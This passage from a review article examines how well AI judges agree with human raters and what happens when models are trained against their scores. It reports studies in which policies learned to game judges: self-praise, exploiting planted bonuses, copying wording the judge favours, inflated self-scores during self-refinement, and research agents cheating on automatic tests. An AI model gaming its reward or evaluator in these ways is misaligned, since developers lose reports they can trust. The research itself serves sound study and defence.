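| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The correlation within prompts was lower for every judge. These answers came from several models or system prompts, so they probably differed more than a single policy's answers would. In a pilot with 24 prompts, where one model wrote all four answers, recovery was only 2.2% despite an overall correlation of 0.70. The pilot is the closest to GRPO, but its sample is tiny and its reference scores came from another language model.

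The main study has a similar limitation. Landesberg took the reference scores from an existing dataset and doesn't show that people gave them, so the results show how far the two correlations can diverge but don't measure how well GPT-5 agrees with people. The study also involved no training. Its advice to measure agreement separately for each prompt before training on a judge's scores still holds for human ratings. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) measures agreement this way, computing accuracy and rank correlation within each prompt before averaging.

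### People as the yardstick

An alpha of 0.4 could mean that a judge is poor or that people don't agree with each other either. Researchers therefore compare a judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) did this for 100 human-labelled texts from each of 14 earlier studies. On the seven tasks where people agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, had an alpha with people between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven, people's average alpha was only 0.28, while the same models reached 0.29 to 0.44. A fixed requirement of 0.5 would rule out the people as well as all the models on these harder tasks.

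On the harder tasks, the models agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. Agreement between people is a useful benchmark, but a model can exceed it because each person's judgment contains some noise. The noise in both people's scores lowers their agreement with each other, whereas a judge that predicted the average opinion perfectly would add none of its own. If two people's scores correlate at r and their errors are independent, this ideal judge would correlate with each of them at √r, so an r of 0.64 would give 0.8.

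*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) compared coherence ratings by a GPT-5 judge with those of 36 participants. The judge's ratings followed the group's average more closely than 29 of the participants' ratings followed the average of the others. The paper estimates that the judge was equivalent to about two human raters, meaning that the average of two randomly chosen participants tracked the rest of the group equally well.

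An AI judge looks better than it is when its agreement with a group's combined score is compared with the agreement between individual people. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) had three people and three AI judges rate the political stance of 200 texts. The median human rating and the median AI rating correlated at 0.85, while pairs of people correlated at 0.77. But combining ratings reduces noise, so the averages of two separate groups of three people should correlate at about 3 × 0.77 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 0.91. By this rough standard, the AI panel agreed with the human panel almost as well as a second human panel would.

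High agreement also doesn't prove that the scores are correct. If human raters and the AI judge both give high scores to the same confidently stated mistakes, their scores will agree closely by any measure.

### A test for replacing a person

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a yes-or-no test of whether a judge can stand in for a human rater. It requires at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items:

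1. The people and the judge all rate the items.
2. The researchers leave out one person and check, for each item, whether the judge or that person is closer to the remaining people. A tie counts for both.
3. They test whether the judge's success rate is higher than the person's success rate minus an allowance, which reflects how much more a person costs. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
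4. They repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the judge is closer to the others on 35 of 100 items, the person left out is closer on 40, and they tie on 25. Counting ties as successes for both, the judge's success rate is 60% and the person's is 65%. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge's rate must be significantly above 45%, and it barely passes (p = 0.04) before the correction for several tests. With an allowance of 0.1, it fails. A judge can therefore pass while being slightly worse than the people it replaces, which may be acceptable if it costs far less.

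Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of the datasets with some form of prompt. With plain instructions and no examples, none passed on MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot conversations, or on SummEval, where they rate summaries. When the prompt included four scored examples, two models passed on SummEval. Asking a model to reason step by step made it worse in 45% of cases.

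GPT-4o failed the test on MT-Bench even though it matched the experts' majority vote on 68% of conversations, while pairs of experts agreed on 66%. Each conversation had only about two expert ratings, so leaving one expert out usually meant comparing the judge with a single other person. The noise in that person's ratings makes it hard for any judge to pass, so the failure reflects a lack of evidence for GPT-4o rather than evidence against it.

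The SummEval results show why a judge that does well on this kind of test may still be useless as a reward. Without examples in the prompt, Mistral 7B had the lowest correlation with the experts (0.12) among the six models, but the highest chance (62%) of being at least as close to the other experts as the person left out. For GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.54 and the chance was 48%. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to an imbalance in the ratings. As noted for GPT-3.5, a judge can stay close to people's ratings just by always giving the most common score, but a policy can't learn from a reward that is the same for every output.

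In many large projects, different people rate different items, so it's impossible to leave out the same person on every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to this situation. It repeatedly draws a few human ratings for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and compares agreement within the group before and after. The judge passes if the replacement doesn't lower agreement by more than a set margin. About 100 items are often enough.

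### Agreement in different fields

The claim that AI judges agree with people comes largely from a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues, which introduced MT-Bench. It found that strong judges matched human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat, according to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026). JUDGE-BENCH, a later collection of 20 evaluation tasks assembled by Bavaresco and colleagues, showed that agreement varied widely with the task and with the expertise of the human raters. The judges in both studies are now obsolete, but newer results still vary by field.

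*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* collected 13 studies that reported how often an LLM judge gave the same rating as experts. The rates ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. These are raw percentages from different tasks and scales, so chance agreement may explain part of the spread.

An average can also hide large differences between criteria. One of Calderon's datasets contains ratings, on ten criteria, of the emotional support that language models offered to queer teenagers. Every judge passed the test on sensitivity, but none passed on four other criteria. The failures tended to involve emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. With images of skin lesions, all the judges that could read images passed on colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A reward that averages such criteria would mix reliable scores with unreliable ones.

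The most relevant evidence comes from a study of legal sentencing, because the researchers used their AI judge in training. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO to predict prison sentences in Chinese criminal cases. The model lists the facts that should affect the sentence, such as a confession or the sum stolen, and the AI judge scores the list. This score makes up 20% of the reward, and the rest depends on whether the predicted sentence falls in the right range.

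To check the AI judge, the team had three legal experts score the model's lists for 200 cases on a scale of 1 to 10. The team combined the experts' scores by majority vote, or used the median when there was no majority.

| Rater | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 0.637 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3-32B with the combined expert score | 0.587 | 0.554 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with the combined expert score | 0.451 | 0.431 |
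| GPT-4o with the combined expert score | 0.324 | 0.318 |

Chen and colleagues chose Qwen3-32B and describe its scores as reasonably aligned with the experts'. The comparison makes the model look somewhat better than it should, because if pairs of experts correlate at 0.637, a fourth expert should correlate with the average of three others at about 0.73. The 200 lists also came from 200 different cases, so the correlation doesn't show whether the judge can rank several lists for the same case, which GRPO requires.

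The judge's score still seems to have helped. At five checkpoints during training, the model was 1.1 to 3.9 points more accurate on a separate set of 1,698 cases than a version trained without the judge. A judge can apparently be useful without matching an expert, at least when a checkable result supplies most of the reward.

GPT-4o did worst in this study, and Chen and colleagues suspect that it had seen few Chinese legal texts in training. Every case was both Chinese and legal, so the result can't separate the effect of the language from that of the subject. It does show that a judge validated on English chat may be a poor choice for other languages or subjects.

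Partial credit makes factual correctness harder to judge, though it should still be easier to judge than style. In *AuthTrace* (2026), which tests answers to questions about a single author's writings, a Qwen judge and one human annotator scored 200 answers from 0 to 3. Their scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.78. Most disagreements were between a 1 and a 2, over how much credit to give an incomplete answer. When the scale was reduced to correct or incorrect, they agreed 82% of the time. AI judges also had trouble with factual accuracy in summaries. On SummEval, most judges passed Calderon's test for coherence and relevance but failed it for fluency and for consistency, which is whether a summary's claims match the article.

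None of these studies measured agreement on creative writing. Tastes differ, so human raters probably agree less there, and a judge's score would be harder to check.

Many of these figures come from researchers checking their own judge, often on a small sample. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI models, six people each labelled 30 answers as breaking a rule or not. They agreed with the judge 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71) and with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). These results are close, but kappa between pairs of people ranged from 0.63 to 0.93, with 30 items per pair. A sample this small is enough to identify a very bad judge but not to show that a good one is as reliable as a person.

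Such checks can also make a judge look more reliable than it is. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used a judge to classify how models respond when a user disagrees with them. On the hardest category, which has four options for what happens to the model's original claim, kappa was 0.52 between the judge and an expert and 0.54 between two people. The paper suggests that the distinction is difficult for people as well as for the judge. But on the items where both people chose the same option, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. These were presumably the clearer cases, so the judge must have made mistakes that people didn't. The judge's agreement with people on these items rose to 85.2% when the four options were merged into two.

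### How the choice of items changes the figure

The same judge can look nearly perfect or barely useful depending on which answers it compares. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) report that their judge, Qwen2.5-32B, preferred the same answer as people in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs, or 99.7% excluding ties.

The pairs were designed to be easy to separate. Each question came with a list of what a particular user wanted from the answer, which the judge also saw. A language model wrote one answer to satisfy the list and another to avoid satisfying it. In the first round, human annotators flagged unsatisfactory answers in 156 pairs, and the team had the model rewrite them. In the final set, people rated the two kinds of answer about 4.9 and 1.5 out of 5 on average for meeting the user's wishes.

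Without the list, even the most accurate of the 17 general-purpose reward models and judges tested, Gemini 3 Flash, chose the right answer for only 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the subject. When it was given the list and information about the user, its accuracy on the same pairs rose to between 98% and 99%.

Ma and colleagues then used Qwen2.5-32B to score answers from a small model with 0.5 billion parameters. After training or best-of-16 selection, the small model's average scores were between 0.01 and 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 97.5% figure is weak evidence of how well the judge ranks these answers, which were mostly poor and probably resembled each other far more than the answers in the test pairs did.

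Landesberg measured the effect of easy pairs directly by adding deliberately unhelpful answers to his test. The accuracy figures cover only pairs to which GPT-5 gave different scores:

| Answers compared | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two similar answers | 67.6% |
| A similar answer and a deliberately unhelpful one | 98.2% |
| All pairs together | 88.2% |

Including the unhelpful answers raised the correlation over all answers from 0.47 to 0.82, but the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart. A policy's answers to one prompt are usually similar, so the first row is the best guide to how the judge would perform in training.

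As in the spacecraft experiment, comparing answers directly helped. When GPT-5 had given both answers in a pair the same score, its direct choice between them was right 78.5% of the time. But comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately when there were four answers to choose from and computation was limited.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Random scoring errors partly cancel out over thousands of training steps, but systematic errors don't, and a policy can learn to exploit them. A bias matters in training if it affects some answers to a prompt more than others.

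Leniency is the least harmful in this respect. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judges score answers to 5,000 prompts from 1 to 10. The better answer in each pair often scored above 8, but some judges gave the worse answers an average between 7 and 8. GPT-4 had decided which answer was better, so the study doesn't measure agreement with people. Uniform leniency cancels out within a prompt, as shown earlier, so the damage comes from compression, which pushes the scores of good and bad answers closer together.

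Ma's judge scored good answers lower than people did and bad answers higher. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the good answers an average of 0.97 and the bad ones 0.12, while the judge gave them 0.86 and 0.39. The gap was 0.85 for people and 0.47 for the judge. If the judge shrank every gap evenly, GRPO would largely correct for it, as it would for raters who use a narrow part of the scale, but it can't restore a difference that the judge missed completely.

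A preference for long answers does more harm, because answers to the same prompt differ in length. Some of a judge's apparent agreement with people may also come from length and style. Ma and colleagues trained a simple classifier that used only features of style, such as word count, sentence length and amount of punctuation, and it picked the right answer for 62% to 65% of pairs. One of the reward models they tested was right for only 49% to 59%. However, rewriting all the answers in different words changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 points, which suggests that the models weren't relying on particular phrases.

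Answer length can help predict scores overall and still be a poor guide to which of two answers is better. When Landesberg used length to adjust the judges' scores, their overall correlation with the reference scores rose by an average of 38%. But the adjusted scores were 3.7 points less accurate at choosing between two answers to the same prompt, a loss that the overall correlation doesn't show.

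Answer order affects judges that compare answers, as in the earlier results for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, but not judges that score each answer in a separate request.

Judges also tend to prefer text they wrote themselves. DeShong and colleagues cite research that links this preference to how familiar the text is to the judge, not only to which model wrote it. This matters when a model scores its own answers in training. A fixed bonus for its own writing would apply to every answer in a group and cancel out, but familiarity varies between answers, so the judge could favour the most predictable answer over the best one. DeShong and colleagues tested for this bias in an experiment with a coaching model for dental hygiene students, and no judge met their criterion for it. No expert had graded the answers, so they couldn't check whether the judges' scores were accurate.

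A judge that scores several qualities may really be scoring one quality several times. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) tested AI assistants that start work before the user asks. Judges' scores for how far users would trust each assistant mostly followed how well it had done its tasks, and hardly changed when it acted more independently than the user wanted. In a separate study with 30 people, trust fell sharply after one such overstep, even if the work was correct. A rubric with separate entries for competence and trustworthiness would in effect count competence twice.

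Finally, a judge may give the same answer different scores on different occasions. Repeating the request shows how large this variation is, but consistent scores aren't necessarily accurate. A judge that always picks its most likely output can give identical scores every time and repeat the same mistakes. DeShong and colleagues describe a study of two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), which also tested two small judges, shows that noise in the human ratings doesn't always explain weak agreement. Its nine human raters scored 300 answers, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.967, far higher than in most studies of this kind.

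Averaging repeated scores from one judge therefore helps only a little. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, adding more human raters brought their average much closer to the general opinion, while adding more runs of the same judge brought modest gains. Different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, but one model tends to repeat its own. Combining different models may work better. DeShong and colleagues cite a study in which a panel of small judges from several model families matched human raters more closely than one large judge did.

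## What happens when a model is trained hard to raise an AI score?

The model's answers usually improve at first, but long training can lead to over-optimisation, where only the score keeps rising. A judge that agrees well with people on ordinary answers can still cause this, because training makes high-scoring answers more common, including those the judge overrates.

### How a rare mistake becomes a common one

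Suppose half of a model's ordinary answers are good and worth 8 out of 10, and the other half are poor and worth 4. The judge scores 95% of these answers correctly, but gives the remaining good ones a 4 and the remaining poor ones an 8. One in every hundred of the model's answers has a style the judge overrates, so it always gets a 10 when it is worth 2. A developer who checks the judge on 100 random answers will see one of these overrated answers on average, and has a 37% chance of seeing none.

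The model now writes n answers, and the judge picks the one it scores highest:

| Answers to choose from (n) | Overrated style chosen | Average score from the judge | Average true worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 4% | 7.8 | 7.4 |
| 16 | 15% | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| 64 | 47% | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| 256 | 92% | 9.8 | 2.4 |

If 1% of answers have the overrated style, the chance that at least one of n answers has it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, and the judge picks such an answer whenever there is one. Choosing from four answers helps, because it mostly removes poor ones. Choosing from 64 gives a worse result than not choosing at all, even though the judge's average score keeps rising as n grows. Reinforcement learning has the same effect, because an overrated answer gets the largest advantage in its group.

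The judge's random errors do little harm here. Without the overrated style, the average true worth would level off at 7.8, compared with 8 for a perfect judge. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a more general result. If a score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, and both are normally distributed, a fixed share of any gain in the score is real:

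share = variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of noise)

When the variances are equal, the share is one half. This kind of noise wastes some of the training but never lowers quality. Quality can fall only if there is another kind of error, such as one concentrated among the highest-scoring answers.

### Measuring the peak

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI also made the best-known measurement of over-optimisation. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it pick the better answer in 100,000 pairs, then used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Finally, they optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

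The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas describe the change in the gold score:

best-of-n selection: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. With best-of-n selection, quality peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it returns to that level at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The team chose the best-of-n formula using selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

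Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less than the team expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and so gained less from training, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance.

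Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and worked out how the amount of data matters. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of K, the achievable gain in quality grows roughly in proportion to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

Comparisons give information only about the answers in them, and the best of many random answers improves very slowly as their number grows. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The formula also implies that developers should let the policy move further from its starting point when they have more data, but only in proportion to log M.

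A gold model can't reproduce the mistakes people make, or the difference between what they choose and what they want. But human ratings showed the same pattern in Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation experiments, described earlier.

### When a language model is the judge

To detect over-optimisation against an AI judge, researchers need a second assessment of the policy's answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the policy every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and looks for a growing gap between their scores. A gap alone proves little, because one judge may just be more generous, but a fixed bias like that can't make the gap grow. The method can miss over-optimisation if both judges overrate the same style, because both scores will rise as the style spreads.

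In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. The reward came from a judge that applied a weighted rubric. One set of runs used a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and the other a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as the second opinion.

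Every 25 steps, the team took the criteria that the judge had just begun to count as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits the panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
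| New credits the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Score on HealthBench (medical runs) | Peaked at 0.293 at step 200 | Reached 0.316 at the end |

The weak judge had an agreement rate of 83%, but by the end of the medical run, the panel disagreed with most of the credit the policy was newly learning to earn. HealthBench, a separate test with criteria written by doctors, confirmed the decline. By step 450, the policy trained with the weak judge had lost a quarter of its earlier gain. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters learned to exploit the weak judge to about the same extent.

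The judges' mistakes fell into three types of similar frequency. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or made a related but different claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training.

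A judge can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. When the panel used the rubric on the medical questions, it preferred the policy trained with the strong judge for 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the original model for 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

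Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the design of the rubrics is the cause. The rubrics put about 90% of their weight on what an answer should contain and only 9% on errors and other things it should avoid. A rubric writer can list the facts that belong in an answer, but not every way it could be wrong or long-winded. During training, answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. The evidence is a correlation, since the team didn't train a model on rubrics with more weight on errors.

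The panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other, but no humans rated the trained policies' answers. The three panel members could also share a bias against long answers that patients wouldn't have.

### More accurate judges can be worse rewards

Choosing the judge with the best test accuracy doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained two kinds of judge to compare stories, one that reasoned before choosing and one that chose immediately. The policies learned from these judges' comparisons through DPO on newly written pairs. The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained to predict which of two stories had received more votes on Reddit.

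On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the judges that chose immediately did, at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But in seven of eight matched tests, the gold judge rated the policies trained with the judges that chose immediately as better.

In one run, a policy and the reasoning judge that scored it each had 4 billion parameters. The policy's Elo rating, which is based on wins and losses, peaked at 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the peak version would win about 85% of comparisons with the later one. Training had raised the judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%, but a policy trained with an untrained reasoning judge had a slightly higher rating of 542 at the same step.

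This doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge a bad source of rewards. The reasoning judges were trained with reinforcement learning, while the non-reasoning judges had supervised training. The gold judge also had supervised training and chose without reasoning, so its preferences may resemble those of the judges that did better. A limited check with a different judge was inconclusive.

### How a judge's tastes spread

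Real judges have many biases, so a change in a policy is hard to trace to just one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted biases themselves. One judge scored each answer normally, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a certain feature. The four features were particular words, a particular layout, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each bonus on two datasets, one on following instructions and the other on health.

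In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bias, at points ranging from step 68 to step 478. The total reward then climbed while the normal score stalled or fell. On the instruction dataset, the timing depended on whether the feature tended to appear in good answers early in training:

| Planted preference | Odds of the feature in good answers, relative to other answers | Exploitation began | Later score on an instruction-following test |
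|---|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 | 27.3 |
| Particular layout | 0.86 | Step 301 | 27.3 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 | 23.7 |
| None | – | – | 33.3 |

The starting model scored 31.7 on the same test. A feature that often accompanies good answers becomes more common as the policy improves, so training has more chances to reinforce it with the bonus. Self-praise mostly appeared in worse answers, so the policy took longer to learn it. A short training run might therefore have missed this bias, even though it did the most damage.

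The damage didn't always show up when another language model judged the answers. On Arena-Hard, the policy that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5, while the policy trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the evaluating model favored the same features. The bonus they planted was probably larger than most natural biases, since they counted an answer as successful if its normal score was above 0.5. But they cite reports of longer answers, flattering tone and self-praise in systems without a planted bias.

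*Echo-N1* (2025) describes training a model to chat like a person. One reward model, which ignored the context of a reply, did reasonably well when the team tested it on its own. But when the team used it in training, the policy learned to write natural-sounding replies without regard for logical consistency.

Judges are less clearly the cause of uniform style. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) followed two model families through their stages of training. Their stories became more predictable after the first stage, but when the models judged which of two stories was more creative, none favoured the predictable one more than its untrained version had. Predictable writing may therefore come from other parts of training, although training a policy against a judge for long enough could still amplify a weak preference. Separately, every trained judge failed a basic test of competence that both untrained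 models passed.

### A model that scores itself

A model that scores its own writing may miss its mistakes. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this with human ratings. GPT-3.5 was both author and judge. The judge scored a college application essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, the author rewrote the essay, and they repeated this five times. Three people with humanities backgrounds then rated each version using the same rubric, without seeing the other versions.

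At first, the judge's scores were close to people's. After several rewrites they were much higher, and in the last round they stayed high while people's scores fell. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where both sets of scores kept rising. People's scores for depth, detail and style levelled off after one rewrite or later declined. When GPT-4 did both the rewriting and the judging, its scores were still too high, but people's scores rose in the later rounds.

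The team blames blind spots that the author and judge share because they are the same model. That can't be the whole explanation, because a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that saw only one essay at a time gave scores close to people's. The gap was no longer statistically significant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts. Sharing the whole conversation seems to have mattered as much as sharing a model. The experiment revised the text but didn't train the model, so it doesn't show how quickly self-scoring goes wrong in the self-rewarding training described earlier.

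### Remedies tested with people

Human ratings of the final outputs are rare in this research, but Pan and colleagues provide one example. Their results suggest that a self-scoring model should judge each new draft without seeing the history of earlier ones. This takes almost no extra effort, but they tested it only on a few rounds of editing.

*CogEvol* also reports that the share of pages human testers found unusable fell from 25% to 10% after the team added the program described earlier, which operates each page. The samples seem to have been only 24 and 30 pages, so this difference could be due to chance. Scores for games on the team's own interaction test rose more clearly, from 18.8 to 57.6 out of 100, but that test measures the same behaviour as the new reward.

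A common response to exploitation is to rewrite the judge's instructions, but this can fail. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic process for improving an AI agent raised the agent's score from 23.1% to 80.0%, largely by copying wording that the judge scored highly. The researchers also revised a code-quality judge's prompt six times, comparing its verdicts with expert labels for 54 repositories. The judge came to agree with the experts on the ten cases used for tuning, but not in general. The researchers conclude that a judge can underweight or ignore a written criterion.

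Using several judges helps with errors that only one of them makes. In the first example, a second judge that gave the overrated style a 2 would solve the problem if the reward were the lower of the two scores. As noted earlier, panels of judges from different model families can match people more closely on fixed outputs. Aouad and colleagues also cite work in which combining reward models reduced over-optimisation. But the two judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, both from OpenAI, made the same kinds of mistakes, so a panel of similar judges might add little protection.

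### Remedies tested only against other models

A KL penalty is meant to limit the drift towards answers that the judge can't score reliably. Gao and colleagues found that it worked no better than stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting policy, the penalty raised the proxy's score but left the gold score unchanged. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

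Stopping early requires knowing when quality has peaked, and the judge's own score doesn't show this. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, that score was highest at or near the end. They propose a signal that needs no other judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and they measure how much less probable the same answers are when the rubric is removed. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. This signal correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of them in every run. However, it can't detect a bad rubric, because a policy that has fully learned one will look successful.

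Asking another model to look for exploitation is less reliable. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) tested whether models could find the exact commands that AI research agents had used to cheat on automatic tests. The best model, Claude Opus 5, had an average F1 score of 65 out of 100. F1 combines the share of flagged commands that were cheating and the share of all the cheating that the model found.

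Reference answers and reward limits are meant to keep a policy away from extremes. *POLARIS* (2026), a method for training small models to write long stories, adds human-written stories to GRPO training and caps the reward. In the first example, a cap of 8 would make the overrated style tie with good answers. If the judge broke ties at random, it would choose that style only about 2% of the time, no matter how many answers it compared. But a cap also hides real differences above it, and the cap would have to be low enough to remove the advantage of a flaw nobody had discovered yet.

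Retraining the reward model on the policy's new answers addresses the drift more directly, especially if people supply fresh judgments. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit without testing it. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, its final gold score rises by

β × d × log k

Four stages would add 1.39 × β × d. The gain is largest where over-optimisation is worst, because β measures how strongly over-optimisation lowers quality. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the new labels are as good as the old ones. Human raters' new labels might be worse if the policy has learned to write answers whose faults are hard to see.
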